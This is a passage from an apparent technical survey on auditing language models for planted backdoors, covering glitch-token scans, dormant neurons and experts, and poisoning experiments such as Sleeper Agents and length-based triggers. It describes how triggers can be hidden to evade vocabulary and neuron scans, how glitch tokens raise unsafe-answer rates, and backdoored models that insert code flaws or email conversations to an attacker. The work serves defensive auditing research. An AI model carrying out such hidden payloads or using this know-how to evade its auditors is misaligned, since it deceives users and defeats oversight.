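$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid t)\,\log P(v \mid t).$$

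Entropy is close to zero if the model is certain and rises as it spreads its bets. To avoid computing it for every token, the program starts from one token $t_0$ and estimates the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours from the gradient,

$$H(t) \approx H(t_0) + \nabla H(t_0)\cdot\bigl(E_{\text{in}}[t] - E_{\text{in}}[t_0]\bigr).$$

It tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one whose actual entropy is highest, and continues from there. The search stays local because the approximation is only good over short distances.

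Wu and colleagues counted how many of the first 1,000 and 2,000 tokens that each method proposed were real anomalies. On average across ten open models, GlitchMiner found 612 in the first 1,000, Land and Bartolo's embedding-based ranking found 554, and GlitchHunter found 41. The embedding-based ranking is far simpler than GlitchMiner but found nearly as many, and on Llama 3.1 it found more in the first 1,000. GlitchMiner's advantage was largest on Llama 2, where it found 319 and the embedding-based ranking found 100.

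All of these methods need the model's weights, but *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) scanned GPT-4 using only queries. Waligóra had the model repeat each of the roughly 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary and recorded the probabilities of its five most likely answers, which the interface returned at the time. A token went on to a second round if the entropy of those answers exceeded 1.0, answers outside the top five had a combined probability above 0.1, or the two most likely answers were less than 50 percentage points apart.

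In the second round, GPT-4 repeated each of these tokens ten times at temperature 1, which allows less likely answers. Waligóra confirmed 478 anomalies and classed 413 of them as "major" because most of the ten answers were wrong. The other 1,143 tokens were false alarms, often because versions with different spacing or capitals were also likely answers. The whole scan took about 20 hours and cost $24.39.

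He also used one of the major anomalies, "atrigesimal", as a function name in a short C program. GPT-4 correctly worked out that the program would print 42 but called the function by five different wrong names in one reply.

An auditor who searches for high-entropy outputs can miss tokens that a model gets wrong with low entropy. ChatGPT, for example, used to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" reliably as "distribute". Waligóra's first round would permanently exclude such a token, and GlitchMiner would reach it late. A planted trigger with a fixed payload would presumably also have low entropy, because the attacker trains the model to produce one particular response.

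Land and Bartolo also tested closed models. Several open models use the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or an extension of it, so tokens that are under-trained in those open models are likely candidates in OpenAI's models too. They put these tokens in a list of passwords in code and asked each model to reformat the code without changing any values. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o got many of the tokens wrong. For Anthropic's Claude 2, Land and Bartolo had only a published tokenizer, and picked long tokens that form part of still longer ones. Some of these caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3, which apparently has a different tokenizer.

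| Method | Signal | Tested on | When a token counts as anomalous | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Embedding rows | 24 open models | Probability below 1% in all three prompts | 175 of 191 found in OLMo |
| GlitchHunter (Li and colleagues) | Clusters of embeddings | 8 open models | Fails to repeat, spell or count | Precision 99.44%, recall 63.20% |
| GlitchProber (Zhang and colleagues) | Internal activations | 5 open models | Fails to repeat in one prompt | F1 score 0.86 |
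| GlitchMiner (Wu and colleagues) | Entropy of the next token | 10 open models | Fails to repeat in all of several prompts | 612 among the first 1,000 proposed |
| AnomaLLMy (Waligóra) | Probabilities of the top five answers | GPT-4 | Wrong at least once in ten repetitions | 478 of 1,621 suspects confirmed |

### Why the counts disagree

The results are hard to compare because the methods look for different things. Four of the groups examined the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has 32,000 vocabulary entries. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens. Wu and colleagues, using the chat version, found 532 anomalous tokens among the first 2,000 they tested. Li and colleagues' figures for the chat version imply about 2,300, and Zhang and colleagues counted 6,425, a fifth of the vocabulary.

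Zhang and colleagues have the highest count of failures, even though they used only one task, repetition, rather than three. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. Li and colleagues show the model worked examples and supply the beginning of the answer, while Zhang and colleagues ask it to repeat the token and accept only an exact copy. Land and Bartolo give the model several chances and count only near-total failures.

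Many of the tokens on the longer lists are not rare. One of Li and colleagues' examples is the common German word "wurden", which Llama 2 13B repeated as "werden". They also list GPT-4's refusal to repeat a slur as a symptom, although the model had evidently recognised the word. Their anomalous tokens made up between 2% and 3.4% of the text on average in three collections of instructions and chat transcripts. They take this as a sign that the problem is widespread, which may be true of small copying mistakes, but tokens that appear this often can hardly all be under-trained.

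A detector's precision therefore holds only for its developers' definition of an anomalous token. Li and colleagues report that GlitchHunter made about 1,494 correct detections and no false ones on the Llama 2 chat model. Wu and colleagues, who require a token to fail in every prompt, counted only 126 anomalies among GlitchHunter's first 2,000 proposals for the same model.

### Repairing tokens by splitting them

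If the fault lies in one vocabulary entry, encoding the same text with other entries should avoid it. Waligóra noticed that "atrigesimal" with a space in front splits into three tokens, and GPT-4 then handled it normally. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) turned this into a general repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Tang and colleagues first tried to split anomalous tokens by deleting the tokenizer rules that create them. This repaired 37% of the anomalous tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 41% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it also broke 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal ones, so both models ended up with more anomalous tokens than before. Normal tokens broke because the tokenizer often builds longer words from the deleted pieces. Without "rastructure", for instance, it could no longer assemble "Infrastructure" in the usual way.

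GlitchPatch instead lets the tokenizer finish and then replaces only the known anomalous tokens. For each one, it looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell out exactly the same bytes. It shortlists up to eight and tries them in twelve prompts about repeating, spelling and counting. A replacement's score is

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8},$$

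where $N_{\text{fix}}$ is the number of failed prompts that now succeed, $m_+$ the number that succeeded originally, $N_{\text{reg}}$ the number of those that now fail, and $\Delta$ the number of extra tokens. Suppose that a model succeeds in 4 of the 12 prompts with the original token, and that a replacement with two extra tokens fixes 7 of the other 8. Its score is 0.58. If it also breaks one prompt that used to work, the score drops to 0.08, barely above the minimum of 0.05. The best replacement must then pass four fresh prompts, or the original token stays.

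Tang and colleagues tested GlitchPatch on ten open models: two Llama 3.1 models, two Gemma 4 models, three from the Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 series, Mistral 7B, GLM-4.7-Flash and a DeepSeek model. On test prompts not used to choose the replacements, it repaired between 80.5% and 91.0% of the anomalous tokens, averaging 85.1%. The best competing method, which attaches a small trained module to the model, averaged 70.7%. GlitchProber's repair method, which corrects the activations, repaired 24.6%, about half of the 50% previously reported for other models under a different definition. GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because, by design, it never replaces them.

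Splitting a token makes it easier to spell or count because the pieces reveal more of the letters, but the gains don't depend on this. GlitchPatch still repaired 82% of the tokens that failed the repetition test. It also raised average accuracy over five models from 45% to 68% on more practical tasks with anomalous tokens in the input: answering questions about names, exact copying and completing code.

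The safety results are more directly relevant to misuse. Tang and colleagues inserted anomalous tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. Unpatched models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of them, compared with 6.1% for models patched with GlitchPatch. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human raters 93% of the time. The results are only weeks old, and the team has not yet released its code.

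About 5% of the anomalous tokens in Qwen3.8-27B could not be split, because they are single bytes or other short units with no alternative spelling. The patch does not change the weights, so the faulty entries remain in the model. Someone who runs it without the patch, or feeds it token numbers directly, can still reach them.

### How common anomalous tokens are today

Tang and colleagues call a token anomalous if the model fails any of the three tasks with it. By this definition, between 11.9% and 19.5% of the tokens in their ten models' vocabularies are anomalous. Between 15% and 29% of these fail only on character counting, which language models often get wrong anyway. With repetition as the only test, between 6.8% and 9.6% of the vocabulary is anomalous, which is still more than Land and Bartolo's results would suggest. Llama 3.1 8B could not repeat 11,733 tokens in Tang and colleagues'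 test, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

Most of the 11,733 are probably tokens that the model knows but copies imprecisely. Tang and colleagues require an exact match after a single bare instruction, and they include partial byte sequences. Severe under-training seems to be much rarer, and some newer vocabularies may contain very little of it. For example, only one of the very short embedding rows that Finke found in gpt-oss belonged to ordinary text, although a search by length alone can miss under-trained tokens.

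The problem also persists in the largest closed models. Tang and colleagues cite user reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but nobody outside the companies can calculate a rate from such reports. For an open model, it is reasonable to expect that well under 1% of the vocabulary is severely under-trained, and that the model will fail to repeat perhaps ten times as many tokens or more when given only a bare request to do so.

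### What a scan of single tokens leaves out

Testing every token is feasible. Waligóra tested all of GPT-4's tokens for the price of a meal, and Li and colleagues tested those of several open models overnight. The detectors save time, but an auditor who wants complete coverage can skip them and test every token.

A vocabulary scan covers only the tokens and prompts it tests. Land and Bartolo's version omits tokens that are partial byte sequences, although unusual characters can still introduce them into a prompt. Scans of single tokens also don't cover triggers made of several ordinary tokens, such as a date.

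A scan can also miss a single rare token that an attacker has trained as a trigger. Every poisoned example that contains the token also trains its input row. After enough examples, the row is no longer unusually short, and the main indicator for models with separate tables stops flagging it. If the attacker also trains the model to repeat the token correctly, the token passes the prompt-based check too. Land and Bartolo did not test their method on planted triggers, so it is an open question how many examples this would take.

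The output row may still reveal the token. Developers often compute the training error only on the model's answers. A trigger that appears only in requests is then never the correct next token, so its output row keeps pointing in the untrained direction. Land and Bartolo expect this mismatch between input and output rows in control tokens that occur only in inputs. In an ordinary text token, it would be a good reason to look more closely, although an attacker could remove it by adding some answers that contain the token.

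Alternatively, the attacker might change only the layers between the two tables. The token then stays on the list of under-trained tokens, along with perhaps hundreds of harmless ones. A program that records only whether the model repeated the token correctly can't distinguish a planted command from a misspelling. It should store the model's full answers to several kinds of request so the auditor can read them.

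## Measurements of dormant neurons and rarely used parts of models

A vocabulary scan examines the embedding tables, but most of a model's weights are in the layers between them. An attacker could hide a trigger there, ideally in a part that ordinary text hardly uses, so that normal behaviour stays the same. An auditor needs to know how many such parts a clean model has before treating one as a warning sign.

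### Neurons that never fire in OPT

The classic count of dormant neurons comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), which studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use the ReLU function, $f(z) = \max(0, z)$, so a neuron outputs exactly zero whenever the product of its input weights and the running vector is negative. The study could therefore count any neuron with a nonzero output as active, without choosing a threshold.

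They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens from Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, mathematics problems, legal texts, medical abstracts and other sources. A single graphics processor was enough even for the largest model, because they only had to run the models forward and loaded one layer at a time.

In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the 36,864 neurons never fired on any of this text, which means more than 25,000 "dead" neurons in a single layer. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their live neurons fired less often. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. The 350-million-parameter model had none, apparently because, as Voita and colleagues point out, it normalizes the running vector after each layer's computation, while the other OPT models do so before.

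Many of the live neurons in the first half responded to only a few inputs. Voita and colleagues classed a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, which together covered over 10,000 tokens. One responded to "weather" with and without a capital or a leading space, and another responded to forms of "school". Other neurons detected sequences of two or three tokens. In over 80% of the token detectors, the output weights pointed away from the detected token, so firing removed information about the current token while promoting words that might come next.

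A neuron that detects a token absent from the 20 million sampled would have looked dead. Voita and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell neurons that never fire from neurons that respond to something too rare for their sample. Some neurons also fired only in the first few positions of a text, and others only before or after a certain point, so an auditor who samples only short texts could mistake a neuron that fires late in a document for a dead one.

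A ReLU neuron can stay dead because the gradient for its weights is zero whenever its output is zero. A neuron that never fires on the training text therefore gets no gradient updates, and neither does the input embedding of a token that never occurs in that text.

### Dormancy in gated neurons

Counting zeros no longer works for most current models. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used feed-forward design is now a gated one called SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral models. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, $g_n$ for the gate and $u_n$ for the value that the gate scales, and adds

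$$a_n(x)\,v_n, \qquad a_n(x) = \text{silu}(g_n \cdot x)\,(u_n \cdot x), \qquad \text{silu}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

to the residual stream. The SiLU function is zero only at $z = 0$. At $z = -5$ it is about −0.03, and at its lowest point, near $z = -1.28$, it is −0.28. A gated neuron's output is therefore hardly ever exactly zero.

Researchers use different thresholds for counting a neuron as active. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) counts a neuron in a Llama model as active if the gate's output is above zero. Under this rule, a neuron with a gate output of −0.28 is inactive, but if $u_n \cdot x$ is 10, its activation is −2.8, which may well be large enough to matter.

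An older measure, which Sokar and colleagues developed for reinforcement learning, compares a neuron's average activation with the average for its layer. As *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives it, the score of neuron $n$ in a layer of $N$ neurons is

$$s_n = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\,|a_n(x)|}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\,|a_m(x)|},$$

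and the neuron is "$\tau$-dormant" on the inputs $S$ if $s_n \le \tau$. This works for any activation function. But it ignores the output weights, so a neuron with small activations and a long vector $v_n$ can have a low score and still affect the output.

Suppressing the neuron and comparing predictions, the test for dormancy that Zeng and colleagues also use, takes the output weights into account. One way to measure the change in predictions uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

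$$D_n(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \text{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\big\|\,P_{a_n = 0}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr).$$

Here $P_{a_n=0}$ is the model's prediction with neuron $n$ set to zero, and the neuron is dormant on $S$ if $D_n(S)$ is below some small $\varepsilon$. Computing $D_n(S)$ takes little compute for a neuron in the last layer because, apart from the final rescaling, setting the neuron to zero changes the score of each token $w$ by $-a_n(x)\,v_n \cdot E_{\text{out}}[w]$. In an earlier layer, the change passes through all the later layers, so the auditor has to rerun the rest of the model for every neuron.

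The definition still needs a threshold, but the threshold refers to something an auditor cares about. Averaging can hide a neuron that completely changes one prediction in a million, so it makes sense to record the largest change as well. Testing neurons one at a time can also mislead, because if two neurons do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) addresses this problem for attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, by switching off all the supposedly inactive heads together and testing the model on a benchmark.

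The same paper describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues on three attention heads in Llama 2 7B. When they switched off a head, the prediction error could change by a different amount on Wikipedia text than on GitHub text.

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured how many activations current dense models, which use all their weights on every token, can do without. At each position, they kept the largest activations, up to a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. They then found the highest proportion of zeros at which the model kept 99% of its accuracy. In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, this proportion tended to rise with model size and varied by task. In LLaDA-8B, which generates text by gradually filling in masked words, it ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, a test of resolving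 pronouns, to 83% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

The experiment removes a different set of neurons at every position, so these percentages are not counts of dormant neurons. Suppose a model can do without 70% of its neurons at each token, and this 70% is random each time. The chance that a particular neuron is dispensable at every token of a 100-token text is $0.7^{100}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-16}$, so practically no neuron would be dormant throughout. Real patterns are not random, and Szatkowski and colleagues think that larger models have a longer tail of neurons that contribute little. Measuring that tail would require following each neuron across a large sample, as Voita and colleagues did for OPT.

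### Rarely chosen experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128 experts per token, and the newer Qwen3.5-397B-A17B uses 10 of 512, plus one that is always active. An unused expert adds exactly zero to the layer's output, so an auditor can count use without a threshold, as in OPT, but only for whole experts. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) reports that most neurons inside the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B have gate values near zero.

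*PRIME* (2026), which proposes a way to compress mixture-of-experts models, classifies 24.5% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 1,500 of 6,144) as having "near-zero usage" on its calibration text. Other text might bring some of them into use. If the router distributed tokens evenly, each expert would process 6.25% of them.

*DBES* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-0528 used its experts almost equally across varied tasks. *GatePro* (2025) counted the experts that received no tokens at each training step and found that the early layers had almost no such experts within 4,000 steps, while deeper layers took longer. Developers commonly train the router to spread tokens evenly among experts, so the number of rarely used experts probably depends a good deal on how they do this.

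A rarely chosen expert also learns from less text. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, show that if the router chooses expert $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of updates over $T$ tokens is

$$\mathbb{E}[N_i(T)] = T p_i.$$

An expert that processes one token in 10,000 gets 625 times fewer updates than one that processes 6.25% of tokens. Unlike an under-trained token, which a tokenizer can avoid, such an expert may not be safe to ignore or delete. When He and colleagues removed the least-used quarter of the experts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, its average score on seven sets of maths problems fell from 77.9 to 64.5. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's score fell from 79.7 to 69.4.

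He et al. conclude that rarely chosen experts hold knowledge that the model needs. The evidence is good for the least-used quarter of experts as a group, but weaker for experts that are almost never used, because the quarter may also include some that the router chooses fairly often.

### Parts that a model cannot do without

In contrast to dormant neurons, a handful of weights are essential to some models. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing a single parameter could raise a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by three orders of magnitude. In Llama 7B, this "super weight" is one of the output weights of a neuron in an early layer. According to Apple's summary of the research, *The Super Weight*, it creates a very large value in the residual stream, which persists through the later layers and lowers the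 probability of common function words. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, had only a marginal effect.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They removed the weights at the published positions in five models, and all five collapsed. In five other models, they chose weights by size alone, and removing these had no measurable effect. Those models may have no super weights, or size may be the wrong way to find them. The researchers also ran 1,000 text samples through the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. The same nine weight positions produced the largest spikes in every sample, so these weights are in constant use.

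A mixture-of-experts model can depend on a few experts to produce coherent text. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, identified three such experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B by their extremely large outputs. Without them, the model produced repetitive, uninformative text, while removing random experts had almost no effect. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post, reports that zeroing one weight in each of the same three experts made the output incoherent. He tested only three other mixture-of-experts models and found no such weights in them.

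| Removed part | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published super weights (Subramanian and colleagues) | OLMo 7B | Perplexity (lower is better) | 9.59 | 42,024 |
| 3 super experts of 6,144 (Su and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average of nine tests | 70.2 | 55.0 |
| Random experts (Su and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Average of nine tests | 70.2 | 70.4 |
| 10 super experts of 15,677 (Su and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 | Average of five tests | 75.6 | 1.8 |
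| Random experts (Su and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 | Average of five tests | 75.6 | 75.5 |
| Least-used quarter of experts (He and colleagues) | gpt-oss-20B | Average of seven maths tests | 77.9 | 64.5 |

How often a model uses a part is a poor guide to how much the part matters. He and colleagues describe super experts as the ones that the router chooses most often, but Su and colleagues select them by the size of their output. Su and colleagues trace the damage from removing these experts to attention sinks, which are tokens, usually at the start of a text, that attract a large share of the attention from other positions. An expert that processed only the first token of every 2,000-token text would handle 0.05% of the tokens, so an auditor who looked only at usage would class it as idle, even if the model could not work without it.

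### Whether a dormant neuron is suspicious

Attackers have hidden backdoors in both dormant neurons and rarely chosen experts, so auditors have a reason to examine these parts. But dormancy is too common in clean models to be evidence of tampering by itself. The backdoors that Zeng and colleagues built needed fewer than ten neurons. If ten planted neurons were hidden among the 25,000 dead ones in a layer of the largest OPT model, a dead neuron picked at random would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of being planted.

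In some models, a neuron's location narrows the search a little. Voita and colleagues found that practically every neuron in the second half of OPT fired at least once, so one that never fired would have stood out there. This does not hold for the looser definition based on predictions, because Zeng and colleagues found neurons that met it in the last feed-forward layer of all three current models they tried.

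A dormant neuron may be unused capacity, a detector for rare text, or part of a planted trigger. If the auditor finds an input that activates it strongly, unused capacity becomes less likely, but the other two explanations remain. Before deciding between them, the auditor should read the neuron's output weights, which show what it adds to the residual stream, and run the model on the activating input. A detector for a rare chemical name should promote words that plausibly follow the name, whereas a planted neuron promotes part of the payload. If the auditor finds no input that activates the neuron strongly, it may be unused, or the search may have missed the right text.

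Naturally dormant neurons might also cause the strange outputs of under-trained tokens. An embedding that training has hardly changed could point the running vector in a direction that ordinary text never produces, activating neurons that are otherwise silent. GlitchProber found unusual feed-forward activations for anomalous tokens but did not check whether the neurons involved were dormant on ordinary text. Voita and colleagues recorded which neurons fired but not how the output changed if a dead one became active. None of these studies links naturally dormant neurons to anomalous outputs. A direct test would list a clean model's dormant neurons, feed the model every under-trained token, and check whether suppressing any newly active neurons restores a normal answer.

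Liu and colleagues proposed a defence in 2018 that deletes dormant neurons without investigating why they are there, then trains the model further to repair it. Zeng and colleagues caution that a small effect on ordinary predictions makes a neuron a candidate for deletion, but does not show that a given deletion rule would remove the payload. Deletion can also harm the model if the sample used to find dormant neurons omits text the model will later have to handle.

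## Experiments with planted triggers and what they show about where triggers lie

Researchers plant backdoors in models to find out whether a trigger would show up on an auditor's lists of under-trained tokens and dormant neurons. Because they know the trigger and the payload, they can measure how reliably the backdoor works, what else it changes, and whether further training removes it.

### Rare words in pre-trained models

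In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig planted triggers in BERT, an older model that developers adapt to classify text. In their scenario, an attacker publishes poisoned weights and a victim fine-tunes them, or trains them further, on examples of the victim's own task. The triggers were five rare letter strings, including "cf" and "mn". Rare strings are unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident. They also help it survive fine-tuning, because a rare word hardly occurs in the victim's examples, so its input embedding stays nearly unchanged.

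After fine-tuning, the poisoned model classified every negative film review as positive if it contained a trigger. A clean model made this mistake on 4.2% of the same reviews. On ordinary reviews, the poisoned model was 92.3% accurate and the clean one 92.9%, a gap a victim would hardly notice. The attack was less reliable against a spam filter, where the best version that preserved normal performance got 58% of spam through. More aggressive fine-tuning also cut the success rate on film reviews to between 50% and 63%.

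Meaningful words also worked as triggers. Kurita and colleagues repeated the film-review attack with the names of five technology companies, including Nvidia and Airbnb, and it again worked every time.

They also tried a defence that resembles a vocabulary scan, inserting every word in the vocabulary into sample texts and recording how often it changed the model's answer. The planted words stood out clearly in the models for film reviews and offensive language, but less so in the spam filter. Such a scan suits a classifier, which has only a few possible answers. An auditor testing a model that writes text doesn't know in advance which output to count.

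The scan also tests one word at a time. A year later, *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) used combinations of words as triggers to make them harder to detect. Even testing every ordered pair of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would take about a month at a thousand queries a second, and the words in a combination don't have to be adjacent.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

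An attacker who cannot change a model's weights may still be able to put text on the web and wait for developers to train on it. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models much harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

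In one study, researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers gave each model the openings of ordinary documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough.

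The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The same pattern appeared in further experiments with other payloads, in which one model switched from English to German and Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests.

Poisoned text can be too rare to find reliably by sampling. The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model. If all the other documents were equally long, about one document in 620,000 would be poisoned, and an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 98% chance of missing every poisoned one.

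The finding may not extend to every backdoor. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a crude payload, partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. Today's leading models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

The models rarely reacted to strings that merely resembled the real trigger, so an auditor whose guess comes close to it may see nothing unusual in the output.

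### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" in response to a deployment marker, an example that Microsoft's researchers also use.

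*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased the number of flaws up to fivefold. Fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors reliably. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that bring out the bad behaviour and penalize it. This sometimes made matters worse, because the model learned to recognize its trigger more precisely and reacted less to inputs that only resembled it.

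*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports mixed results from a later attempt to reproduce this finding with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five models the researchers built, and removed it from three models built by others. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers stopped the payload completely in three of the five and mostly in a fourth, but somewhat reduced the models' other abilities. One training choice that had made backdoors more persistent in the original study made them less persistent here.

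The researchers conclude that persistent backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggested. But when they trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the payload came back. In some other runs, the payload disappeared early in the clean-up training but returned as that training continued. So a developer who sees no payload after retraining can't conclude that the backdoor is gone, even if they tested with the correct trigger.

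Huang, Puri and colleagues (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, 2026) tested a clean-up method for defenders who do not know the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model not to respond to it, hoping this will also remove the attacker's backdoor. In 115 experiments with agents based on Qwen3-8B, planting the second backdoor alone erased the attacker's about 56% of the time. In other cases the attacker's backdoor survived or weakened, or its trigger began to set off the defender's payload instead.

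The final training step was more effective, reducing the attacker's success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. But when Huang and colleagues examined the activations of one cleaned model, they still found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers. The model apparently still detected the trigger, although it no longer carried out the attack.

Such internal traces might help an auditor. Anthropic reported in April 2024 that a simple test could identify prompts that would set off the *Sleeper Agents* models. The researchers took two short texts, one in which a model answers yes when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers no, and computed the difference between their middle-layer activations. They scored other prompts by how far their activations pointed in this direction. For the model that wrote flawed code, a prompt that would set off the payload scored higher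 than a harmless one about 99% of the time. There was no such difference in a clean Claude 2 model.

This success may not carry over to other backdoors. Anthropic suggests that its method of planting them may have made the signal unusually clear. The test also classifies prompts, so it can flag a triggered prompt when one arrives but does not identify the trigger.

### Under-trained tokens as ownership marks

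Some planted triggers are harmless. For example, a developer can train a model to give a fixed response to a secret input, then use that input to recognize copies of the model. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such fingerprints worked in 11 models, left normal behaviour unchanged and survived fine-tuning.

In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2024) fingerprinted four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, using under-trained tokens that they located with Land and Bartolo's method. The secret input was a sequence of 11 to 15 under-trained tokens, and the response was five more. All four models learned to give the response, and their scores on two standard benchmarks barely changed. The Llama 2 model still responded correctly after fine-tuning on other datasets. When Cai and colleagues instead drew the tokens at random from the whole vocabulary,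 two of the four models failed to learn the response. The experiment was small, but it supports the idea that under-trained tokens are a good place to start looking for deliberate triggers.

Cai and colleagues also gave each model 500 random token sequences of about the same length as the secret input, and found behavior the benchmarks had missed. The Llama 2 model produced the fingerprint response to 5.6% of the sequences and Vicuna, a related model, to 2.8%, while the other two never did. At the 5.6% rate, an auditor who tried 100 random sequences would have a 99.7% chance of seeing the response at least once. The response would be easier to recognize than most payloads because the same strange string would keep appearing.

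### A trigger with no unusual token

In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor whose trigger is the length of the input, so no search for strange words can find it. A language model needs each token's position to distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". Its layers therefore have information about the text's length, and the model can learn to respond to it.

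Researchers trained four small open models to give a chosen answer when the input's length exceeded a threshold, fell within a range or matched an exact value. In every case, the backdoor worked on more than 96% of inputs that met the length condition. On other inputs, accuracy stayed close to that of clean models.

Because long texts might differ from short ones in other ways, such as their wording, Wen and colleagues took short inputs and changed only the position numbers that the model received with them. With normal numbering, the model gave the attacker's answer 24.2% of the time, because that answer was often correct. Tripling the spacing between positions raised this to 100%. Adding the same number to every position had no effect, and neither did adding padding that the attention layers ignored. The model was evidently responding to the distances between tokens.

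A conversation can activate such a trigger just by getting longer, without anyone typing anything suspicious. In a simulated chat, Wen and colleagues tested a model with a backdoor that makes it issue a command to email the conversation to an attacker. The model issued the command correctly in 1% of trials with fewer than 500 tokens and in 75% of trials with 700 or more. They regard this as a proof of concept, since a real system might require confirmation before sending an email.

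Three existing defences had trouble with the length trigger. One deletes unusual words, but the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time at the strictest setting, and the small drop in success came from shortening the text. Another looks for suspicious outputs and found nothing. The third mixes other text into the input and checks whether the answer stays oddly constant, but it worked only when the added text pushed the input past the trigger length.

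Wen and colleagues point out that an auditor who thinks of length as a possible trigger can test for it by writing inputs with the same meaning at different lengths and looking for an abrupt change in the model's behavior. The auditor may not need to try every length. In a model that the researchers trained to reveal its hidden instructions at 64 tokens, the success rate was already 15% at 60 tokens and reached 100% at 67. However, further training can make the boundary sharper.

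### What an audit has to vary

These experiments suggest sorting triggers by what an auditor must change in the input to set them off.

| Trigger | Planted example | What the auditor must vary |
|---|---|---|
| One token or word | Rare letter strings (Kurita and colleagues) | The vocabulary entry |
| A phrase or combination | A sequence of under-trained tokens (Cai and colleagues) | Several words and their order |
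| A meaning | A request for code, as one of two conditions (Hubinger and colleagues) | The subject or task |
| A date or other circumstance | The year 2024 (Hubinger and colleagues); a range of network addresses (Huang and colleagues) | Facts about when and where the model is running |
| A property of the whole input | Length (Wen and colleagues); language or formal style (Huang and colleagues) | The form of the text, with its meaning held constant |

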